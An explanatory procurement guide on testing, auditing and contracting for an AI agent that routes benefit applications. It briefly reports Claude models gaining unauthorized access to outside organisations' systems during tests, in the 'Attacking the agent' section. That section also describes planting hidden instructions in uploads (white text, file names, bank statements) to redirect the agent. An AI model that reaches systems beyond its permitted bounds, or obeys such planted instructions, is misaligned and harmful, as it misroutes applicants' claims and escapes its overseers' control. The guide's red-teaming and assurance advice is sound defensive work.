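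A small test in 2024 by Australia's corporate regulator shows why it is worth comparing the agent with staff. People and a language model each summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and the assessors did not know that a model had written some of the summaries. The human summaries scored 81% and the model's 47%. Those scores are of little use for judging current models, but the method still works. The county can compare the agent's error rate with the rate its staff achieved on the same 1,000 files.

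### Setting the pass mark

The county should write down the pass mark before anyone sees a result. By then, the department will have spent months on the purchase and will be more inclined to accept a poor score.

Suppose the county will accept the agent only if it is confident that the agent sends fewer than 2% of complete applications to the missing-documents queue. A pass mark of 20 errors in 1,000 would be too lenient, because an agent with a true error rate of 2% would meet it more than half the time. With a mark of 12 errors, the same agent would pass only about 4% of the time.

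The stricter pass mark can fail decent products. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would make about 10 errors and fail the test roughly one time in five. An agent with a rate of 0.5% would almost always pass. If the vendor objects, the county can offer a larger test, which separates good agents from bad ones more reliably, but it should not change the pass mark after a failure.

### Attacking the agent

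The county also has to test what happens when an applicant hides instructions for the agent in an upload. Testers can put the instructions in white text on a white page, in a file name or in the middle of a long bank statement. They should also include uploads that are odd but honest, such as a form with two different dates of birth.

The rule of three does not apply to attacks, because attackers do not choose their attempts at random. They change their approach until something works, then reuse it. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to make AI models misbehave. Only 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but that amounted to more than 157,000 successes by 1,179 participants. A vendor that blocks 97% of attacks would still be exposed to anyone who sends a hundred.

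The county should treat any successful attack as a fault to fix, whatever percentage of attacks succeed, and then retest with both old and new attacks. It can also limit the damage by not letting the agent approve claims or change bank accounts.

The county should run these tests on a copy of the system that cannot reach anything real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests. An evaluation partner had built the tests, and the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Before testing, the county should try to reach the internet, the live case files and the letter-printing system from inside the test copy, rather than take the vendor's word that the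 copy is cut off from them.

### From pilot to decision

An agent that passes can move to a pilot on live applications. In the first month, staff should route every application as usual while the agent records its choice where they cannot see it. This way, the agent's mistakes cannot harm applicants, and because the agent gets the same files it would get in use, it has few clues that it is being tested.

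Suppose the agent and the staff disagree on 600 of the 10,000 applications. A senior caseworker should review all 600 and a random 300 of the 9,400 on which they agree, since both can be wrong even then. If the caseworker finds no errors among the 300, up to about 94 could still remain among the rest. In the second month, the agent could route applications for one office, with the supervisor ready to stop it.

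The county's pilot should count the cases sent to the wrong queue and the days applicants wait, and treat caseworkers' opinions of the agent as a separate result. The time that staff say a tool saves them may not make their department more productive. About 20,000 British civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024 estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. But when the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of 1,000 licences, it found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

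Before the pilot starts, the county should decide what each outcome will lead to:

| Outcome | Decision |
|---|---|
| The agent meets every pass mark | Approve it for the version tested |
| It passes on typed forms but fails on handwritten ones | Approve it for typed forms; staff route the rest |
| A hidden instruction changes the queue | Hold approval until the vendor fixes the fault and a retest succeeds |
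| It misses the main pass mark | Reject it, or let the vendor try once more on new files |

Someone other than the manager who asked for the agent should make the decision and sign it. The signed record should give the model version, instructions and settings, because a later change to any of them may require a new test. The county should also set aside some labelled files for that test, since the vendor will have seen the others by then.

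## Relying on outside auditors and certificates

The county's own tests show how the agent handles the county's files, but not whether the vendor protects applicants' data on its own servers or whether its engineers check updates before releasing them. Most counties cannot send staff to inspect a software company, so they rely on auditors who have already done so.

The vendor may offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate, and the model's developer may have commissioned its own audit. Each of these covers something different, though a salesperson can present any of them as proof that the product is safe.

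| Opinion | What the assessor examines | Assessor | Frequency | What the buyer can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI | Certification body | Full audit every three years, smaller audits in between | Certificate with a stated scope |
| SOC 2 | Controls that the vendor states it has | Licensed independent accounting firm | Usually yearly | Detailed report, normally under a confidentiality agreement |
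| AIUC-1 | Whether AI agents meet a set of security, safety and reliability requirements | Auditor accredited for AIUC-1 | Retests every quarter | Certificate; test results on request |
| Commissioned frontier-model audit | Whatever the developer and auditor agree on | Specialist evaluator | No fixed schedule | Often only a public summary |

### Management systems and stated controls

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. A certified vendor should have someone in charge of AI risk and a routine for finding and fixing problems. But the standard sets no maximum error rate, and the certificate covers the organisation, not the agent. A vendor could record that its agent misreads one payslip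 in twenty, decide to accept that risk, and keep its certificate.

The county should ask for the statement of applicability, in which the vendor lists the controls it uses from the standard and justifies leaving out the others. It should also check that an accreditation body has approved the certifier, because anyone can issue a certificate. The market is young. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits, reports that the accreditation body ANAB granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation only in September 2024. O'Bannon (2026) reported in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* that certifiers were still entering the market in July 2026.

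SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. An independent accountant examines a vendor's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add the others. For the benefits agent, the county should look for processing integrity, which is whether the system processes data completely, accurately and on time. It should also ask for a Type 2 report, which covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, because a Type 1 report covers only their design on a single date.

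Suppose the vendor says that two engineers approve every change to the agent. The auditor picks 25 of the year's 300 changes and finds that two had only one approval. The auditor lists this as an exception in the report but may still give a favourable overall opinion, so anyone who reads only the opinion will miss it. Even a clean result would show only that engineers approved the changes, which could still have made the agent worse.

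A SOC 2 report can also leave out companies that the vendor depends on, which accountants call a carve-out. If the agent sends applicants' documents to the model's developer for processing and the vendor's report carves the developer out, the county also needs the developer's own report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that some leading developers commission conventional security audits such as SOC 2, but they found that outside checks on attacks specific to AI were far less developed.

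The AICPA is consulting on a revision to SOC 2 that would cover AI more fully. According to Umesh, the draft adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and automated decisions. Points of focus guide an auditor in applying a criterion, but the existing rules don't require a vendor to address each one. If the AICPA keeps that approach, a report could meet the new criteria and still contain little about hidden instructions in uploaded documents.

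Comments on the revision close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves it, it will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, although firms may adopt it earlier. Most SOC 2 reports that reach the county in 2027 will therefore follow the current criteria. The AICPA has also opened a second consultation, on how vendors describe their systems in these reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

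### Certificates for agents

AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closer to what the county wants to know, because assessors test how the agent behaves. According to Fieldguide (2026), a certified vendor that sells agents to accounting firms, the standard covers data protection, operational boundaries, resistance to attack and error prevention. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that a static assessment is not enough for agents, because their behaviour can change with the context, the tools available and the responses they get from other systems.

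Quarterly retests deal with part of that problem. But if the vendor replaces the model two weeks after a test, the agent could sort about 25,000 of the county's applications before the next test. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, as Sensiba notes, so two vendors with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different requirements.

Fieldguide announced that its certification validates that its agents "operate safely" in high-stakes work. The county should take such claims to mean only that the agent met the requirements on the cases the assessor tried, which did not include the county's handwritten forms. The county should ask how many attempts and failures there were in the certificate's tests, and apply the rule of three to any result with no failures on ordinary cases.

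In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two parts complement each other. If the agent resists every attack in the technical tests but the SOC 2 report lists changes nobody approved, the county has reason to doubt that it is getting the version that passed.

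However, "business risk" is mainly the risk that a company loses money. If the agent chooses the wrong queue and a family waits six weeks for rent support, the vendor may lose no money, so the county still needs its own test on complete applications.

### How certificates connect to insurance

AIUC also sells insurance. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, describes AIUC's business as "certification, auditing, and insurance for AI agents." An insurer that will pay for an agent's mistakes needs to know how often the agent makes them, and a certificate gives it a common way to compare vendors. A certified vendor might get cover it could not otherwise buy, or a lower price. It is still unclear how often insurers offer certified vendors better terms.

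Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for AIUC, see promise in having insurers pay for audits, since an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. AIUC's incentives are mixed, because a strict standard should reduce claims but a lenient one would bring in more customers to certify. If another company pays the claims, AIUC has less to lose from being lenient, so the county can ask the vendor which insurer would pay.

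Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others sell policies designed to cover it. They add that exclusions often have to wait for government approval. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude certain claims arising from generative AI. Since 2025 Armilla has sold policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI product performs worse than expected.

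Many ordinary insurance policies do not mention AI, which leaves both sides to argue about coverage after something goes wrong. The usual one-page proof of insurance may not show an AI exclusion, so the county should ask for the full policy wording, including amendments. The most relevant policy is probably the vendor's professional liability cover, since the most likely harm is a delayed payment rather than an injury. The vendor's insurer can confirm in writing whether that policy covers the agent's errors.

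Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks when they buy from frontier developers. They expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. The benefits agent's risks are of the first type.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

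An audit of the developer can range from a short test of one model to years of inspection. Some outside assessments do not check the developer's claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) notes that assessors sometimes only add expertise or capacity to a developer's internal testing. A developer could truthfully tell the county that outsiders "took part in testing" even if they had only worked as extra staff.

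Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences visible. A higher level means the auditor takes less on trust. It does not mean the developer is safer, because an auditor could conclude with great confidence that the developer's safeguards are poor.

An AAL-1 audit takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests one system from outside by sending it prompts and reading the answers, and can switch some safeguards on and off. The auditor also sees a limited set of internal documents and mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. The auditor might conclude that it "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." A reader can conclude that the system has no glaring problem of the kind tested, but the auditor could easily have missed an ability that takes more skill to draw out, or anything the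 company hid.

An AAL-2 audit takes at least several months. The auditor gets partial access to the systems' internals, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, and records of past incidents. It also interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the developer's own tests, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. A reader can be fairly confident that, in the areas the auditor sampled, the developer was not careless and did not show only its best results. The auditor still assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving it.

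At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years, has full access to every model, and can examine any process or decision. It also tracks how the developer uses its computing power, which would reveal an undisclosed large training run. Someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit. This audit should catch most concealment, but an elaborate fraud that compromised the monitoring itself could still succeed.

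AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company will try to cheat. Several independently chosen teams monitor the company continuously, using tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026 the paper considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. It expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in 2027 if investment began soon. It gave cost estimates that it called very uncertain: $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

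The White House accord does not specify a level, so a signatory could keep its promise by hiring an auditor for an AAL-1 audit. METR's first review of Anthropic's risk report, which relied on the company's internal version of that report, is closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2. The county can ask the developer which level its auditor worked at, and should assume AAL-1 or below if the developer cannot answer.

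Even a careful audit can mislead a customer about the model it is buying. Developers run many versions at once, including cheaper ones and ones made for particular customers, and an auditor may examine only the best known. The county's vendor might use a cheaper version that the auditor never saw. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit reports to list what the auditor left out and why, and they want the conclusions to lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially. They also suggest that a developer publish a summary of the report, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. If the county cannot get the full report, it should ask for that statement.

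### A prototype for finished products

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside assessment for finished AI systems, designed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. They tried it on two systems, one of which resembles the county's agent. The assessment has four parts: a chart of who is responsible at each stage of a project, interview questions for everyone from executives to the people affected, a scoring grid and a report template. The assessor uses the grid to grade the process people followed separately from the results, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and then gives the entire system one of four ratings in the report. One of these ratings means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge, so a vendor that withholds its records cannot get a clean report.

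For the first trial, the researchers interviewed four people about a private firm's tool for tagging business documents. Managers had pushed for the project to show that they were doing something with AI, and nobody had adequately consulted the staff who would use the tool. One designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for," and the firm never deployed the tool.

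The second trial involved seven people working with a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. It revealed two problems that an accuracy test would have missed. One user wanted to know how the model would affect people but had no way to find out, and the three successive teams that had worked on the tool had lost knowledge along the way.

The evidence for the method is still thin. Kim and colleagues did not collect data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so they tested the interviews but not the assessment of results. Most of the six experts they consulted thought the method sound, but one could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to it, and three said it needed changes for companies that use someone else's model, as the county's vendor does. The university centre that funded the research had several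 sponsors, including PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance. The materials are public, so the county can use the interview questions without hiring anyone.

### Why independence is hard to get

In most of these arrangements, the company being audited picks the auditor, pays it and negotiates the scope of the audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected.

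Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors in other fields may have to limit any one client to 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that served only the six signatories of the accord, all equally, would earn about 17% of its fees from each, more than either limit.

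Assessors also depend on developers for access, even when they take no payment from them. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to share its next model, so an assessor may soften its findings to keep its access.

Auditors can also have a conflict of interest when they advise the companies they audit. Accounting firms already sell AI risk assessments and model validation, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. A firm that helps a vendor design its controls and later audits them is checking its own work. Desai, who runs Schellman, warns about this in her criticism of the White House accord, which doesn't define what makes an auditor qualified or independent. She also worries about what happens when a developer disputes a serious finding or tries to narrow the audit's scope.

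Evidence from another industry suggests that it matters who pays the auditor. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and three other economists studied auditors who measured pollution from factories. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories, as was usual, systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it does not show how much the payment alone contributed. Emissions are also easier to recheck than an agent's safety.

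An independent audit is not enough if its scope is wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) treats independence and scope as separate questions about any assessment. The group's later analysis, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change much. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, and researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audit reports. US agencies have also been able to decide for themselves which of their AI uses are high-impact.

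### Remedies and what they cost small vendors

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy. Desai wants assessors to reveal their commercial relationships before work begins, explain their methods and accept independent quality reviews. These rules would suit established firms like hers, but that is not a reason to reject them, and a small assessor can disclose its clients at almost no cost.

Brundage and colleagues would go further, requiring waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers and limiting the sale of advice to audit clients. Such rules could leave too few auditors, since the group estimates that specialist non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety evaluation. As a compromise, they would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

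Other proposals would create new institutions. Brundage and colleagues favour an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw an auditor's credentials, like the board that has overseen US financial auditors since the Enron scandal. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. In *Going pro*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) consider how AI assurance could become a profession. Accreditation would help the county spot unqualified assessors, but assessors would probably pass the cost on to vendors.

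Mandatory audits are the most ambitious option. Johnson (2026) writes in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want them, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is that audits may not measure the right thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

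Price is another concern. If a rule required the county's vendor to buy even a $300,000 audit and the vendor had 30 customers, each customer's share would be $10,000. The same bill would matter little to a developer with thousands of business customers. Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to take part if assurance becomes too expensive, and Brundage and colleagues expect that some startups would abandon products. A vendor that builds on someone else's model does not need a frontier-model audit, so buyers should ask it only for evidence about its own product.

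The county could also change who pays for testing, without waiting for a law, by splitting the bill with other counties. If ten counties wanted the same agent and an independent assessor quoted $80,000 to test it on their applications, each would pay $8,000. The counties would choose the assessor, set the scope and receive the full report. The vendor would only have to provide a test copy and answer questions.

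### How to read a certificate

When the vendor sends a certificate or an audit report, the county can check it in this order:

1. **Scope.** Find the exact name of the organisation, product and service that the assessor examined. A certificate for the vendor's head office or its payroll software is no evidence about the benefits agent. Look for carve-outs, especially the model's developer.
2. **Version.** Compare the model, settings and tools with those the county will receive. Check which edition of the standard the assessor used as well.
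3. **Period.** Note the dates the assessment covers, which may end months before the date on the cover. If a SOC 2 report covers the year to June and the county signs in December, ask the vendor what has changed since then and whether it can confirm this in writing.
4. **Exceptions.** Go past the overall opinion to the failed tests, the reservations and the areas the assessor did not examine. For each failure that could affect applicants, ask what the vendor fixed and who checked the fix.
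5. **Assessor's interests.** Ask who chose and paid the assessor, whether it also advised the vendor or sells it insurance, and whether the vendor could veto or edit the report. Confirm the assessor's accreditation with the body that granted it, and the certificate with the organisation that issued it.

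## Writing the evidence into the contract

Suppose the vendor's engineer says on a video call that the company tested the agent on 3,000 benefit applications, including handwritten ones. The county signs, and six months later it learns that the test used only 300 applications, all typed. Most commercial contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, which means the signed document replaces anything the parties said or wrote beforehand. If the contract never mentions the test, the vendor has broken no promise in it. The county might still sue for misrepresentation, but it would have to prove that the engineer made the claim, that the claim was false, and that it influenced the purchase.

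A buyer can attach the vendor's written answers and test reports to the contract and have the vendor warrant them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, which the Australian government offers to its own departments, has an optional warranty for this. The seller promises that the service meets the claims the seller made to the buyer during the purchase and in public, for example on its website. The National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends a similar term for security, requiring the vendor to keep the safeguards that the buyer reviewed during due diligence, or substantially similar ones.

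The county also has to keep the vendor's standard terms from overriding these promises. A caseworker logging in for the first time may have to click "I agree" on a licence that disclaims all warranties. Under the Australian template, such click-through terms have no effect.

All this has to happen before the contract is signed, because the buyer's chance to negotiate largely ends then. Kim and Kesari report that state AI contracts in one national dataset lasted seven years on average. The contracts they analysed in three states averaged only about one provision on transparency, a category that includes audit rights and reporting duties.

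### The European and Australian model clauses

Buyers can start from published clauses instead of drafting their own. The fullest set is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which a public body attaches to its ordinary contract. A community of public buyers supported by the Commission published a first version in September 2023. It released the current one on 5 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*.

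The clauses for high-risk systems largely follow the duties that the AI Act will place on their makers. A European buyer can therefore hold a vendor to most of these duties by contract before the law requires them in December 2027. Before delivery, the vendor must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must continue this process throughout the contract. The vendor judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a buyer with a firm limit has to write it into the contract.

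A light version covers systems that are not high-risk under the Act but could still harm people. An article-by-article comparison published by the Oregon State Bar found that it has nearly the same terms as the high-risk version on risk, testing, documents, logs and oversight. It leaves out the articles on quality management, formal conformity assessment and audit. But it requires the vendor to help the buyer assess the effect on fundamental rights and explain individual decisions, both of which are optional in the high-risk version. A benefits office that uses the high-risk version should include both options.

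While the EU was still negotiating the Act, Sanchez-Graells warned in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that if AI providers could decide for themselves whether a use was high-risk, public buyers might also game the choice between the demanding and the light clauses.

Australia published its own model clauses on 17 March 2025, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no327*. The contract template followed later that year and covers AI delivered as a cloud service. It has one set of AI terms for off-the-shelf products and another for products the seller configures or builds for the buyer. The county's agent would need the second set. A buyer using the first set should check its cross-references, because in version 1 the terms on approving a new underlying model refer to clause numbers in the second set, which the buyer is supposed to delete.

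| Subject | EU high-risk version | EU light version | Australian template, configured systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Vendor runs a risk process throughout the contract | Much the same | Optional: vendor sets up an AI risk system or follows the buyer's policy |
| Testing | Before delivery, against measures set in advance; in the buyer's own environment on request | Much the same | Vendor tests to a government technical standard; buyer may test too; optional trial with a right to leave |
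| Documentation | Technical documentation and instructions, due at delivery | Much the same | User instructions and regular test reports, both optional |
| Human oversight | Staff can override outputs and stop the system | Much the same | Buyer can stop the system or order the vendor to; vendor gives staff guidance on overriding outputs |
| Audit | Once a year, or after a substantial modification | No audit article | Access to premises and records after reasonable notice |

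The EU and Australian clauses are both optional. The European Commission labels its text a working document that does not reflect an official position. Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) note in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* that the Australian clauses are not mandatory, but expect other customers to follow them at least in part.

There is little evidence of how often buyers use them. The Oregon State Bar article describes the EU clauses as rapidly becoming a source of best practice for private contracts, but it relies on law firms' recommendations and names no signed contract.

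Australia's Department of Finance added AI terms to the standard work orders that government agencies use to hire outside consultants. If the agency consents to the use of AI, the consultant may use only systems the agency has approved, and must check their output and keep detailed records. These terms cover a consultant's own use of AI, not the sale of an AI system, and the department may not have taken them from the model clauses. Pollock (2026) reported in *DMP2's Software and Cloud module updated to combat ambiguity, unclear guidance* that buyers and sellers on a government software panel had asked for clearer guidance on AI provisions and warranties. This suggests that people are trying to use such terms and finding them hard.

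### Promises about tests and results

The county should first ask the vendor to warrant that it ran the tests it described, on the version it is selling, with the results it reported. If the report is wrong, the county has a claim without having to prove that anyone lied. Vendors usually object that a past test cannot guarantee how the agent will behave next year. The common compromise is to warrant only the past test's date, version, number of cases and number of failures. For tests that the model's developer ran, the vendor confirms only that it has handed over everything it received. The EU clauses make this easier to check, because the documentation must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

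A contract can secure the evidence by requiring the vendor to deliver documents. Under the EU clauses, delivery includes the technical documentation and instructions for use, so a vendor that supplies working software without them has not finished delivering. The documents must be good enough for the buyer or a third party to judge whether the system meets the contract. Vendors object that this exposes trade secrets, so the parties often settle on a full version for a few named reviewers and a summary that the buyer may publish.

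Under that compromise, the county must keep the right to tell applicants how the agent handled their files. Kim and Kesari describe an Idaho agency that refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits because it considered it a vendor's trade secret. Arkansas could not explain the details of a model it used to determine Medicaid benefits. The Australian terms for configured systems let the buyer disclose the information it needs for informing the people affected or for legal proceedings.

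A performance threshold defines "accurate" with a number. The EU clauses require an appropriate level of accuracy and leave the figure to an annex, which contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. A buyer that forgets to fill it in will end up arguing about what "appropriate" means. The Australian template has a broader promise, that the system "does not cause harm to any person". This promise is harder to use, though it looks stronger, because a single delayed claim might breach it. Vendors will either refuse to sign it or sign it carelessly and dispute it later.

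Vendors object to thresholds because the result depends partly on the buyer's files. The objection is reasonable, since the county could start accepting blurrier photographs. To address it, the parties can agree how to draw the sample, exclude the kinds of file the vendor has said it cannot handle, and require a repair rather than a penalty the first time the system misses the threshold. An ordinary uptime guarantee cannot replace the threshold because, as the National Law Review points out, a system can be available but still impaired because its output has got worse.

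### Rights to check

An audit right lets the buyer check more than the vendor's documents. Under the EU high-risk clauses, the vendor must open its premises, explain its risk management and make staff available for interviews. The buyer may send an independent auditor and may publish the conclusions. If the audit finds a breach, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a vendor that misses the deadline is in default. The buyer pays its auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, also pays the vendor a reasonable fee for its costs. In Australia, each side generally pays its own costs.

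Vendors object to buyers' audits because they disrupt work and let outsiders see other customers' data. A vendor with 30 customers could face 30 audits a year. In a common compromise, the buyer accepts a recent independent report, such as a SOC 2 report, but keeps the right to do its own audit after a serious incident or a failed test.

Buyers often overlook the separate right to test the product. Many software licences forbid customers from probing a product's security or publishing measurements of it. The county's testers could breach such a licence by uploading a bank statement that contains hidden instructions. The vendor will worry about damage to its live service, so the contract can let the county attack a separate copy at any time. It can also require the county to report its findings to the vendor before telling anyone else.

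Logs let the county work out afterwards what the agent did. The EU clauses require automatic logging, and the vendor must keep the logs under its control for the length of the contract and hand them over at the end. Real-time access is optional. The Australian template requires logs of the system's decisions and outputs and gives the buyer access to them throughout the contract.

Vendors object to the cost of storage, to holding sensitive personal data for years, and to revealing the instructions they give the model. The county can regularly save copies in its own records and let the vendor delete its copies after a set time. It can also agree that the vendor's instructions stay hidden unless a dispute depends on them. For each application, the county needs at least the time, the model version, the documents the agent opened, the queue it chose, and any change a caseworker made.

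### Stopping the agent and hearing about faults

Contract terms on human control give the supervisor a working way to stop the system. The EU clauses require a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The Australian template requires a "circuit breaker" that the buyer can operate itself or instruct the vendor to operate.

A vendor may object that an abrupt stop could leave work half-finished. Under the Australian terms for configured systems, a vendor that reasonably thinks an immediate stop would do greater, irreversible harm must contact the buyer at once to agree on a solution. A vendor may also object that it cannot be responsible for how attentively the county's staff supervise. Usually, the vendor provides the control and the training, and the county provides the staff.

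The county needs its own incident clause because developers' incident reports to California stay confidential. Under the Australian template, the vendor must tell the buyer immediately about an AI incident or hazard. The county should use the template's wording for off-the-shelf products, which also covers incidents the vendor only suspects, because the terms for configured systems do not mention suspected incidents.

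Vendors object that an agent makes small mistakes every day and that reporting each one immediately would be impossible. The parties can list the serious events, such as a successful attack or a fault that affects more than 50 applications, and require notice of those within 24 hours and a monthly report of the rest. The contract needs a separate clause on how much notice the vendor must give before it changes the model.

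Suspension lets the county stop using the agent, and stop paying for it, without ending the contract. Under the Australian template, the buyer doesn't have to pay while a security incident prevents it from using the service as intended. The buyer can also demand a "cure plan" within five days, setting out the cause of a problem and how the vendor will prevent it from happening again. Vendors fear that a customer short of money will invent a problem. The contract can therefore list what triggers a suspension, limit its length to perhaps 60 days, and require the county to pay the withheld fee if an investigation finds no fault.

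### Other companies in the chain and who pays

A subcontractor clause shows the county who else handles the applications and keeps the vendor responsible for all of them. The Australian template treats the underlying model similarly. The vendor may use only a model that the contract names or that the buyer has approved in writing, and the model must meet the buyer's requirements on country of origin, ownership and where the data is stored. The vendor needs approval before making a change that would break those requirements. If the buyer refuses, the buyer may terminate the contract. The vendor stays fully responsible whatever the buyer approves.

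Even if a small vendor cannot dictate terms to a large developer, it can list the rights it has under its contract with the developer, use them when the county asks, and let the county cancel without penalty if the developer withdraws something the county relies on.

The last terms determine who pays for losses. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, often from claims by outsiders, and a liability cap limits how much one party can owe the other. In the EU clauses, the vendor indemnifies the buyer only against outsiders' claims over intellectual property, data protection or "equivalent rights", and the buyer gives a similar indemnity for the data it supplies. If a family sues because the agent delayed their rent support, the vendor's indemnity probably does not apply. The Australian indemnity is much wider and covers the buyer's losses from any breach or negligence by the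 vendor, reduced by the buyer's share of the fault and subject to the contract's limits on liability.

Vendors object that one bad month could cost them more than the contract is worth. They usually offer to cap their liability at one or two years' fees, with a higher cap for data breaches. The cap may matter less to the county than it expects. If a faulty update sends 2,000 applications to the wrong queue and each takes 15 minutes to recheck, the work would take 500 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost $25,000, which is well within most caps. The heavier losses fall on the families who waited, who are not parties to the contract. Requiring the vendor to pay for the extra staff the county needs to find and correct every affected file within ten working days would help those families more than a higher cap.

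### What a contract cannot do

A contract can assign work and costs, but it cannot change who is legally responsible. When the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, an Irish city that uses a benefits agent will have to assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights and assign competent people to oversee it. The city can pay the vendor to help with the assessment and train those people, and it can recover money if the vendor does this badly. But the regulator will still hold the city responsible, and the European Commission states that its clauses do not change the Act's requirements. Likewise, an applicant in the American county appeals against the county's decision, regardless of the county's contract with its vendor.

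A contract also cannot produce evidence that the vendor does not have. The EU clause on data requires the vendor to ensure that the data used to develop the system is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. According to a drafting note, the clause presupposes that the vendor or its subcontractors have full access to the data. The county's vendor has never seen most of the data behind its agent's model. If the vendor signs the clause unchanged, it may be in breach on the first day. The county could then claim damages but would know no more about the data.

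The data clause works better if it covers only what the vendor controls, such as the applications it used to configure the agent. The vendor can also promise to pass on every document the model's developer gives it and to list anything it requested but did not receive. The county can then test the agent on cases where the missing information matters, or not use it for those cases. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that even the strictest contract is not a failsafe, and that unrealistic demands for transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

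### The Michigan fraud findings

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired Fast Enterprises to design and run the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which included software for detecting fraud. By 2015 the agency, relying on MiDAS, had wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud, according to Kim and Kesari, who also give a total of 40,000. They give the contract price as both $47 million and $52 million. They report a false-positive rate of 93%, meaning about 93 of every 100 fraud findings were wrong. A class action ended in a $20 million settlement.

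The MiDAS contract had no meaningful terms on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits. Kim and Kesari argue that such terms could have exposed the error rate before it did so much damage. They found the same gap in the $78 million contract with Deloitte for the system that replaced MiDAS in 2022.

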